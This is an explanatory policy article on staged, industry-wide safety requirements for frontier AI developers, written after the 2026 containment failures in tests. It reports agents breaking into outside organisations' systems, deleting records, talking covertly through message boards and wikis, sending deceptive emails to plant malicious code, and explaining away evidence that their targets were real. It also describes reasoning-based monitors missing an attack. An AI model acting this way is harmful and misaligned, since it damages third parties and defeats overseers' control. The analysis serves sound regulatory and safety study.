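# Industry-wide safety requirements with staged deadlines for frontier AI developers

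## Frontier AI developers, their regulators and the incidents of 2026

An industry-wide safety requirement is a duty a government places on every company in a defined class, including those that have never had an accident. Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft and medicines impose such duties when a failure at one firm suggests a weakness that others may share. They often stage the deadlines, with some steps due within days and others within years. The idea became relevant to artificial intelligence in 2026, when AI systems at more than one leading developer escaped the tests meant to contain them and entered other organisations' computers. The question is what a government can require of all developers, and by when, after several fail in the same way.

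Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, report that until that summer most governments had balked at mandatory rules on developers' safeguards, and that some security experts expected no change before a "Three Mile Island for AI", an allusion to the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant. As of December 2026, the only deadlines that the leading US developers share are voluntary, and missing them breaks no law. Six companies that signed an accord with the White House agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

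### The developers and the bodies that oversee them

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws define the category by computing power, revenue or spending. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and its underlying GPT models. Anthropic makes Claude, whose versions include Opus, Mythos and Haiku. Google builds the Gemini models, largely at its lab Google DeepMind, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, makes the Muse models. xAI, the maker of Grok, now belongs to SpaceX, which signed the accord. Nvidia also signed, though its main business is the chips that other companies use to train their models. Chinese firms such as Z.ai and DeepSeek release models that anyone can download and run, and the accord does not cover them.

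No American agency licenses frontier models. An executive order of June 2026 invited developers to give the government access to new models 30 days before release, and its wording rules out any mandatory licence. But officials went further than the order. As Kahn and Forlini recount, they put export controls on two Anthropic models for about two weeks that month, and OpenAI said the government had asked it to hold back the first release of its GPT-5.6 Sol model. Since October the White House has had a Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal work on advanced AI under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). One of its first acts was to tell developers to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

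The European Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, a 2024 law that also binds American companies offering their models in the European Union. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, often before release, but cannot order companies to change them. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois have also passed AI laws (Office of Representative Lieu, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch*, 2026). A company may have both legal and voluntary commitments. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists a compliance framework for SB 53 and, separately, a Responsible Scaling Policy that the company describes as voluntary.

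### What counts as an incident, and what a requirement contains

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside the limits its developer set, even if no harm follows. Some definitions are narrower. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, hosts a monitor that separates incidents, which have led to harm, from hazards, which plausibly could. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) bases its classification on a malfunction that directly caused unauthorised access to real systems. The broader definition also includes a false form that a spam filter catches. A regulator looking for early signs of a weakness has reason to want to know about such cases, because a harmless event can expose the same gap as a harmful one.

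Most of the 2026 incidents involved agents, AI systems that act on a computer by themselves. When training or testing an agent, developers rely on containment, the technical limits that keep the agent from reaching anything outside its environment. A common form is the sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with little or no internet access.

When containment fails, a regulator can ask for short-term or longer-term measures. A short-term measure, such as cutting internet access for a class of tests, can be carried out with existing means within days to months and lowers the risk without removing its cause. A longer-term measure changes design, practice or organisation to remove the cause, which takes many months or years. An example would be developing training methods that make a model reliably stay within its task.

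### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, is the fullest account of how the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. It dates the first sign of trouble to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on an internal software server. On 26 May an agent reached the internet from an environment that should not have had internet access. An internal team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who responded to an outage of the server in early July did not know that agents were using it to communicate. Their repairs accidentally erased the agents' messages, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents were online again and had rebuilt their message board.

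The tests measured how well a model can break into software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Agents that were stuck looked for answers on other people's systems. On 9 July one of them took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. On 11 and 12 July agents broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers, obtained limited private data and collected passwords and access keys for databases, code and cloud accounts. They then attacked OpenAI's own network and gained administrator control of a research cluster. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out a smaller part. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

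Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It told the police and published a notice on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its staff linked the alert to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

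That first statement was far from complete. By 30 July, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had accessed four more public services (Abdullahi, 2026, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*). Only the August report showed how much the company had overlooked beforehand, which is the focus of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Anthropic's four intrusions

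OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day. In each, Claude was working on an exercise in which it had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude was told it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the exercises.

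Claude entered the systems of three real organisations. In the case Anthropic judged most serious, Claude took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, and used stolen credentials to go further into that company's infrastructure. In the third, Claude broke into a company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

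The earliest of these intrusions dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed nothing. Anthropic stresses that it found the cases through its own review, before any victim complained. Members of Congress were more critical in a letter to the company, published by the Office of Representative Casar. They pointed out that the review began two days after OpenAI's disclosure and that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the intrusions. The dates support their criticism at least in that the review was prompted by a competitor's disclosure rather than an alarm at Anthropic.

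In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth intrusion that its first review had missed, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The review had not covered the relevant transcripts, which record what a model reasoned and did. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

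The same assessment corrected the July account by adding that the model in the database case had deleted records. It also withdrew the confident claim that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated, since further experiments indicated that the models had been too ready to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. Whether these failures share a cause with OpenAI's is a separate question, because OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, while Claude went through an opening that nobody had closed.

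### Government websites, a police tip line and later cases

Meta joined the first two companies on the list on 5 August, and Google followed in September, when it confirmed a case. A further incident involved the Australian Medicare portal. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents had interacted in unintended ways with the websites of US agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. Transluce, an outside research laboratory, recorded a crude and unsuccessful attack on the Education Department's site by agents presumed to be linked to OpenAI.

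On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a set of milder cases, which it had found while widening its review from cybersecurity tests to other work in which Claude could reach the internet. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that the cases involved federal, state and local government sites. Claude had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a public State Department form, and the department processed none of them. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a homicide, in which it claimed to recall someone matching a description. A spam filter stopped the tip before investigators saw it. Anthropic described the real-world impact of all these cases as minimal, and it restricted some kinds of internet access during testing.

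The dates of the visa forms are uncertain. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* dates 19 of them to August and one to May, without giving a year. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the 19 to August 2025, which may be an error. If 2025 is right, the first of the 19 went unreported for more than a year.

Two attacks reported since then differ from these incidents. In November, Google described Russian-speaking hackers who had set up agents to find and exploit software flaws without human involvement, and who attacked French media, entertainment and education sites, according to Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026). The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that in December an autonomous agent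 tried to obtain cloud credentials at Perplexity, an AI search company, which blocked it, while related attacks obtained such credentials at two other companies. Google's case is one of misuse. The agents did what their operators wanted, and better containment in a developer's test environment would not have stopped them. The same is true of the Perplexity case, unless the agent turns out to have come from a developer's own test.

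### How long the incidents stayed hidden

Most of what the public knows about the containment failures comes from the developers, so the dates below rest largely on the companies' own reconstructions. Toner (2026) argued in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that the July breach became public only because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it, and that existing policy largely ignores the models companies use internally. A coalition of AI policy and safety groups wrote to the Trump administration on 30 July asking for an independent investigation, MeriTalk reported.

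| Event | When it happened | Who found it, and when | Public account | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent first reaches the internet | 26 May | OpenAI team, late May | 26 August | 3 months |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 16 July; OpenAI named itself on 21 July | 5 and 10 days |
| Claude enters three organisations | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | 30 July | About 3 months for the earliest |
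| Claude's fourth intrusion | January | Anthropic, August | September | About 8 months |
| False homicide tip | 18 July | Anthropic, 28 September | 9 October; police told on 7 October | 12 weeks |

In Anthropic's cases, most of the delay came before anyone at the company had noticed the incidents. It published six days after its staff found the first three intrusions. The police waited nine days for word of the false tip. A bill before Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would give developers seven days to report to the Commerce Department. A deadline of that length, starting at discovery, would have changed little for Anthropic. For OpenAI, the effect depends on what counts as discovery. The company went public within two days of the alert of 19 July, but its own staff had seen an agent on the internet without permission in late May. If that counts as discovery, the seven days would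 have run out in early June, about five weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

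## When a failure belongs to the whole industry

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. If these cases have a common cause, a regulator has grounds to make every developer remove it. Otherwise, the regulator can deal with the four firms one at a time. The number of cases is not enough to establish a common cause, because four firms can fail in the same year for different reasons.

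### What makes a failure mode shared

A failure mode is shared when its cause is present at several developers, including some that have not yet had an incident. Someone with the right access should therefore be able to check for that cause at a developer that has had no incidents. For example, they could check whether a test machine has an open internet connection, but "AI models are dangerous" is too vague to check. The cause should also be one whose removal would have prevented incidents at more than one firm.

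A run of similar incidents can have other causes, which call for other responses. If one firm was negligent, meaning it fell below a standard that its competitors met, the regulator should correct that firm. OpenAI's conduct looks partly like this, since its staff saw an agent on the internet in late May and the tests continued. But Anthropic's monitoring was also poor, and it took until August to notice an intrusion from January.

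Unrelated accidents can also happen in the same few months by coincidence, and then it is enough to fix the cause of each one. Or companies working fast may have dozens of weaknesses that differ from firm to firm, so that several firms have an incident every year. No single fix would help much in that case, and a regulator would do better to require sound safety management in general.

### A supplier that several developers use

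Irregular, a company with offices in Israel and the United States, tests how well unreleased models can break into software. Models from all four developers reached the internet from its test environments, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. OpenAI's case at Irregular is separate from the Hugging Face break-in, which resulted from OpenAI's own tests.

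OpenAI's models, like Claude, had instructions that ruled out internet access, but the connection was open. In one exercise, Irregular had given the fictional target a name that matched a real website's, and several models attacked the real site. In May, Google's Gemini guessed a password to enter one company's system and used login details from public records to enter two others, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for its own case, in a statement reproduced in programmer Simon Willison's running list of such incidents (Willison, 2026, *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*).

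The number of separate failures is in dispute. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario and describes the later disclosures as "not materially separate incidents". That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's July account, in which three incidents each involved a different scenario and only one depended on the company name. In another, Claude scanned roughly 9,000 targets after failing to reach the fictional one. The common factor in these cases is the open connection. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* adds that Irregular did not specify how many incidents had occurred. Only three developers had come forward at that point, and Google confirmed its case later.

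A common failure is easiest to trace when it comes from a shared supplier, because the supplier has a list of its customers. Car makers had this kind of failure with Takata, whose airbag inflators were in many brands' cars. A supplier can also fix the fault for all its customers at once. Irregular has cut off internet access for every model it tests until it has a new way of containing them, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

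### Practices and model behaviour in common

Replacing Irregular would have left some common causes in place. When developers test a model's hacking ability, they usually switch off some safeguards, including the classifiers that detect and block dangerous activity, to see what the model can do at its most capable. Anthropic acknowledges that such testing is safe only if the containment works. Yet neither Anthropic nor Irregular had properly checked the internet connection before the tests or watched the logs as the tests ran. Anthropic lists both among the steps that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

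The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had trouble with a similar practice, though no supplier was at fault. From 25 July it tested models with their classifiers off and gave them internet access so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. According to OpenAI (2026), the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several they could not, but did not cover how they could use the open internet. AISI counted 19 cases of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts at two exercises, according to its technical paper, which Willison quotes. In the most serious, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and sent deceptive emails to its maintainers. None of the attacks succeeded. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour.

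Two of the 19 cases involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. Models from two companies went out of bounds in the same environment, which suggests a cause in the models themselves. Developers train models in broadly similar ways, by rewarding them for completing tasks, and a model that has learned to keep trying may do so even when it should stop.

Anthropic's September assessment gives more direct evidence, though only about Claude. It identifies two recurring faults, biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify its actions, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic's researchers edited the transcript of Mythos 5's attack to make it clearer that the internet was real, then re-ran the model from various points. It acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as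 before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%.

Anthropic could not find a single root cause in its training, and it is unsure how well simulated exercises predict a model's behaviour on the real internet. Google reports that Gemini stopped in all three of its cases after recognising a real company. If that is right, the tendency varies a good deal between models. An inspector can check for an open connection in minutes, but would need many careful experiments to establish whether a model is reckless.

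### Searching for the same weakness elsewhere

After a failure, safety engineers conduct an extent-of-condition review, which looks for the same weakness in the rest of the firm or the industry. The best-documented example from AI is Anthropic's search of its own records for tests that should have been sealed off but from which Claude could have reached the internet. Staff stopped all hacking tests on the first day, as soon as they saw suspicious transcripts.

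Anthropic's discovery then reached its competitors through the supplier, Irregular. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and on 29 July Irregular told OpenAI about a case involving OpenAI's own models. This was eight days after OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face break-in, the incident that had prompted Anthropic's search. Irregular says it had informed every affected developer by the end of the month.

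Anthropic's findings depended on where it looked. Its first search, which used an AI agent to save time, missed the January intrusion. The second search began by scanning the 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged.

Both searches concentrated on serious intrusions. Anthropic's search began with open connections, but the milder cases it reported in October showed a different pattern, which it calls persistence, in which Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. In one case a university's online analysis tool returned an error, and an earlier model, Mythos Preview, exploited a flaw in the server to run its own commands and finish the calculation, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

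Anthropic expanded its remedies as its search widened. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that the company cut live web access for all internal evaluations, dropped some public tests and moved others offline. But other developers might copy a weakness in its method. Anthropic found that monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. An industry-wide review would need evidence that does not depend on a model's own account, such as network logs.

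Searches on this scale are also too expensive for most developers, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out. Anthropic urged other labs to carry out similar reviews, but it could not make them do so or publish the results. Google knew of its three cases in July but did not disclose them until *The Wall Street Journal* asked in September. It considered disclosure unnecessary because the model had stopped and caused no harm.

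### How much four disclosures prove

An example with invented rates helps show what the number of cases can establish. Suppose each of six developers has a 10% chance of an incident in any year, independent of the others. There are 15 ways to choose four firms from six, so the probability that exactly four have an incident is 15 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9², or 0.1215%. Adding the much smaller probabilities for five and six firms brings the chance of four or more to about 0.13%, or roughly one year in 790.

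If each firm's chance is 50%, four or more have an incident in 22 of the 64 equally likely combinations, or about 34% of years. Now suppose the firms share a supplier that makes a serious mistake in 12.5% of years. Each firm has an 80% chance of an incident in those years and no chance in other years. Overall, a firm's yearly chance is back to 10%, but the incidents cluster in the years when the supplier makes a mistake.

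| Invented assumption | Yearly chance for each developer | Chance that four or more of six have an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Rare and independent | 10% | 0.13% |
| Frequent and independent | 50% | 34% |
| Rare, with a shared supplier | 10% | 11% |

Four incidents in a year are therefore strong evidence against the view that such incidents are rare and independent. They do not prove a common cause, because unrelated incidents that happen frequently would be even more likely to produce that count than the shared supplier in this example. The only way to tell these two explanations apart is to investigate what caused the incidents.

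A rate as high as 50% is plausible. Irregular puts the incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, and Anthropic's July review found six affected runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But developers run many tests. If one simulation in 10,000 goes wrong, a developer that runs 7,000 a year has about an even chance of at least one incident.

The calculation also wrongly treats the cases as separate observations. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search, which led Irregular to warn the other developers, so incidents that had happened over several months became public close together. After the first two announcements, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that "two lab disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern". By September the count had reached four companies, but all four had used the same tester. A more accurate count would treat Irregular's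 open connection as one failure that affected four developers, and OpenAI's own containment failure and the AISI tests as further evidence. Together these make a stronger case for a common weakness than the number of companies does, because the same behaviour appeared in environments that different organisations had set up differently.

### The argument for binding developers with a clean record

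The argument for a common duty has five steps. First, the cause of the failure is also present at developers that have had no incident. Second, fixing the problem at one firm leaves the others exposed, along with anyone their models might attack. Third, competition gives each firm a reason to put off a repair that slows it down. Fourth, a duty on every firm removes that reason, because no firm falls behind by complying. Fifth, the harm the repair prevents outweighs the burden of making it.

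An example with invented figures shows how the last three steps work. A repair costs a developer $10 million. If its competitors do not make the same repair, it also loses $40 million of business to them. The repair prevents an incident that has a 5% chance of happening each year and would cost the developer $100 million and outsiders $400 million. Acting alone, the developer would give up $50 million to avoid an expected loss of $5 million, so it does not make the repair. For society the repair is worthwhile, because it prevents $25 million of expected harm at a cost of $10 million. The $40 million is not a cost to society, since the competitors gain what the developer loses. If all developers have to make the repair at the same time, the developer does not lose that business.

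The figure for outsiders matters because the victims had no part in the decision. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI covering the risks of OpenAI's tests. Mogull (2026), in *Downwind of the Labs*, describes it as "simply downwind" and compares the incidents to accidents at chemical plants, which governments regulate because the damage spreads beyond the plant.

### Were the incidents too different?

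Opponents can object that the first step is wrong because the incidents had different causes: a broken barrier at OpenAI and an open connection at Anthropic. A rule written for one might do nothing to prevent the other. Anthropic itself described its July incidents as "quite different" from OpenAI's.

Whether a failure belongs to the whole industry depends on how one describes its cause. A useful description is a model with hacking skills running with reduced safeguards, without verified isolation or real-time monitoring. A regulator could look for these conditions at any developer. "Irregular's misconfiguration" is too narrow because it leaves out the Hugging Face case, and "unsafe AI" is too broad to be useful. The table compares two possible requirements against the known cases, and its last two columns are judgements based on the published accounts.

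| Case | How the models reached the internet | Would a check of the connection beforehand have stopped it? | Would live monitoring have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests at Irregular, four developers | Connection left open by mistake | Yes | Probably |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Unknown flaw in a software server | Probably not | Probably, as warning signs came weeks earlier |
| AISI tests | Deliberate access | No | Yes, and monitoring ended it after three days |
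| OpenAI agents on public wikis | Access allowed for web research | No | Probably |

In the wiki case, OpenAI agents training on research tasks spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages through public wikis. Willison's list, the source for this case, has no record of a link to Irregular. Live monitoring covers more of the cases than the other requirement does. Anthropic says its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. Irregular warns that such monitoring is hard because almost all the activity in a hacking test looks suspicious.

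The variety of cases also matters for the second step. Irregular's repair protected all its customers, but correcting the supplier alone would have dealt with only the first row of the table. Ivezic (2026), in *AI Governance Is Repeating Cybersecurity's Mistakes*, sees one underlying lesson in two failures. OpenAI tested its own models without an outside check, and Anthropic relied on a contractor's environment that nobody had verified. In both cases, the company being assessed controlled the evidence.

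### Could a hurried rule fix the wrong thing?

Rules written after a shock may address the most alarming account of it. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, argued that OpenAI had described a failure of its own controls as proof of its models' power. The day after OpenAI's announcement, two members of Congress unveiled a bill that would require large developers to be able to shut their systems down. Klonick, a law professor, thinks the bill addresses an overly powerful machine when the real problem was a careless company. A mistaken rule is also hard to remove. Her example is the cookie notice, which websites still show although it achieves little.

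This is a serious objection to legislating quickly, but Klonick does not oppose common rules. She wants mandatory incident reports, independent audits of containment and testing, liability for harm to third parties, and security standards for internal tests. All of these could apply to developers that have had no incident.

Events since her article, which appeared the day before Anthropic's first disclosure, support only part of her diagnosis. Someone at Irregular had left access open by mistake, but in the AISI tests the access was deliberate and the models still acted outside their instructions. Anthropic has also withdrawn its early view that its incidents were mainly operational failures. A rule that covers only containment would therefore miss part of the problem, as would one that covers only shutting down rogue models. A regulator can reduce the risk of a mistaken rule by first requiring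 steps that address well-understood causes, such as verifying a test's connections, and waiting for better evidence before setting requirements on model behaviour.

### Would a common fix create a common weakness?

If every developer adopts the same fix, a flaw in it exposes all of them at once. The closest example is Irregular, an outside specialist to which developers sent their models partly to get more varied and independent tests. As a result, one open connection affected four companies. Requiring everyone to use a few approved testers, or one approved monitoring tool, could repeat the problem on a larger scale. If the approved tool had the same weakness as the monitors that would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, every developer could miss a similar attack.

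The regulator can avoid some of this danger by prescribing a result and leaving the method to each developer. For example, it could require that no model under test can reach an outside system without permission, and that someone other than the tester confirms this before each run. Developers could then use different tools, so that a flaw in one would not affect the rest. But a regulator needs more expertise to judge five methods than to check for one approved product. Strict isolation also makes tests less realistic. Irregular says some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet.

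### Would the largest firms gain?

Common rules can protect the companies best able to comply with them. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the lawyers, security teams and Washington connections for a demanding certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers do not. Critics argue that a common duty would therefore remove one competitive disadvantage but create another for those developers. They call the likely result regulatory capture, in which an industry's strongest firms shape the rules to suit themselves.

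One reply is to exempt small firms. The shutdown bill that Klonick discusses would cover companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue that train models on $100 million or more of computing. But if a common duty is justified because many firms share the cause of a failure, size is an imperfect way to decide which firms it should bind. A small company that tests a capable hacking model without safeguards has the same weakness as a large one. The duty could instead apply to the activity, so that anyone who runs such tests must isolate and monitor them, and firms that don't run them have no compliance costs. That would also keep the burden low for developers with a clean record, which strengthens the last step of the argument. However, the duty would still be a greater burden on a small firm that runs the tests than on a large one, and a size threshold makes deadlines easier to tailor by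 keeping the number of regulated companies small.

### Are liability and self-policing enough?

The White House has opposed broad AI regulation. One of its officials, Scott Kupor, vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that developers bear much of the responsibility for releasing safe products. As an alternative to new rules, he pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility as one way to hold developers accountable, MeriTalk reports. If companies have to pay for the damage they cause, they already have a reason to prevent it, and no agency has to guess which fix is right.

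In the invented example, full liability makes the developer responsible for outsiders' losses, which raises its expected cost of not repairing from $5 million to $25 million a year. That is still less than the $50 million it would spend if it were the only one to repair. If repairing lost it only $10 million in business, the total would be $20 million, and liability would be enough to make repair the less expensive choice. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much business a careful developer loses to its competitors.

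There is little public evidence on this. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic, said the industry had put competition ahead of safety, according to The Next Web. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours for an evaluation that involves thousands of simulations, which suggests time pressure before a release. But Anthropic halted its hacking tests within a day and Irregular shut off internet access, even though both had competitors. Companies seem to need little compulsion to take such quick measures once they know about a problem. Competition is more likely to delay expensive changes, such as retraining a model so that it stops at a boundary, and there is little public information about how long such changes take.

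Liability also works only if somebody discovers the harm, and the first victims Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. If outsiders in the example can claim for only half of the incidents, the developer's expected cost falls to $15 million, below the $20 million cost of repair even with the smaller loss of business. Mandatory reporting would help, but as Ivezic observes, a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed, so he would add continuous monitoring and checks of the test environment.

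Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, also argue against relying on voluntary disclosure. They support the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would license independent verification organisations to assess developers' safety measures. Freedman heads Fathom, an organisation that promotes this model, so he has an interest in it. Even Kupor does not want to rely on the companies' word. He suggested that outside auditors report to company boards while officials keep the power to verify compliance and enforce it. His proposal is closer to a common duty than to pure self-policing, although MeriTalk's account includes no date or binding requirement.

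### What the developers propose

The heads of three leading developers have asked for common rules. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI published their plans within five weeks of one another, The Next Web reports. All three want independent outsiders to test the most capable models before release. They also want a single body, led by the United States, to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it judges too dangerous.

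Amodei, Hassabis and Altman disagree about how much power government should have. Amodei wants a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a release. Hassabis prefers a body like FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Industry would fund it, government would oversee it, and its reviews would be voluntary at first. Altman proposes an international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would use access to models and markets as leverage. Amodei's plan would bind every developer from the start, but Hassabis's would leave a careful firm at a disadvantage while reviews remained voluntary.

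OpenAI later asked Congress to require prompt written notice whenever a model bypasses security controls. It also promised to bring together other labs, independent testers and national AI institutes to improve shared testing practices. Irregular is preparing a white paper on the subject, and Anthropic has set its own conditions for outside testers. Without a common standard, a tester with several customers may have to follow several sets of rules.

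The developers' support fits the claim that competition holds back careful firms, since a company that fears falling behind has reason to want a rule that binds its competitors. It fits the suspicion of regulatory capture equally well. A better test of their motives would be whether they accept requirements that are harder on them than on new entrants, such as live monitoring of every internal test and training run. All three plans include testing before release, but that would not be enough by itself, because the models at Irregular got out during that kind of testing. A rule that sends more models to outside testers would also have to bind the testers.

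## The legal power to bind every developer at once

A government needs legal authority to bind every developer, even when it has a good reason to do so. The available legal instruments differ in how fast they work and how much evidence they require.

### Five instruments

A regulator's quickest compulsory tool is usually a demand for information sent to every firm. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to report on chatbots that act as companions, using a power that does not require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law. The agency has to show little more than that it has authority over the subject and that its questions are relevant and not too burdensome. A firm can ask the agency to narrow or withdraw the demand. If the firm still refuses to answer, the agency can go to court, and fines may follow. The answers can reveal an open connection or an unmonitored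 test at a firm with a clean record, but the demand cannot force the firm to fix the problem.

An order requires a named firm to do something or stop doing it, and can take effect the day the firm receives it. The regulator normally needs findings about that firm. The firm usually gets a hearing, which in an emergency may come after the order, and can then ask a court to overturn the decision. A firm that disobeys typically faces daily fines and a court injunction.

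A general rule binds everyone in a class, including companies that do not exist yet. An American agency normally has to publish a draft, invite comments and answer the important ones, which often takes more than a year. It has to show that a statute allows the rule and that the evidence supports it, but it does not have to make findings about individual firms. Companies can comment and later sue, though they have no right to individual hearings. A company that breaks the rule faces whatever penalties the statute sets.

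An agency can skip the comment stage for good cause, such as an emergency, but courts read that exception narrowly. Export controls are largely exempt from the procedure. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department used an interim rule to address a loophole in its AI chip controls.

A regulator that licenses an activity can write requirements into the licence. A new applicant must show that it meets them before it starts. Changing an existing licence is slower because the holder can usually demand a hearing, and the US nuclear regulator must also justify most new requirements under its backfit rule. A firm that refuses to comply can lose the right to operate. No American agency has this licensing power over frontier models.

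A voluntary accord can be ready within days, since nobody has to prove anything or hold a hearing. But a company can refuse without legal consequences, as with the White House accord. A signatory that publicly and falsely claims to have taken a measure may be liable for deception, but the penalty would be for the false statement, and the weakness could remain.

### Why a regulator may send everyone the same order

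A regulator that eventually wants a rule may still begin by sending identical orders to every firm, mainly because orders are faster. An order to verify the connections of all test machines could have a deadline of two weeks, while a rule with the same content might still be in draft a year later. American law leaves the choice between orders and rules largely to the agency, as the Supreme Court held in 1947 in *SEC v. Chenery*.

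Separate orders also prevent one firm's win in court from releasing the others, whereas a court that strikes down a rule may free the whole industry from it. The regulator can give a firm with more test environments a later date without changing the requirement. A firm that agrees to its order can waive its hearing, so the regulator has to argue only with those that object.

The difficulty is evidence, because a developer that has had no incident can reply that its competitors' failures prove nothing about its own tests. The regulator then needs to show that the same cause is present at that developer, so it makes sense to demand information from every developer first. Orders also don't cover newcomers until the regulator serves one on each of them. A later rule can cover newcomers and set requirements that need longer preparation.

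### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission has the broadest powers now in force. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can request a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. Because the Commission does not have to suspect a breach, it can ask every provider the same questions. In late August 2026 it began requesting information about security practices.

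If the answers are not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. They can ask for access to the model through a software interface or to its source code. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause.

Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company that ignores such a request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can impose these fines from 2 August 2026. Before fining a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

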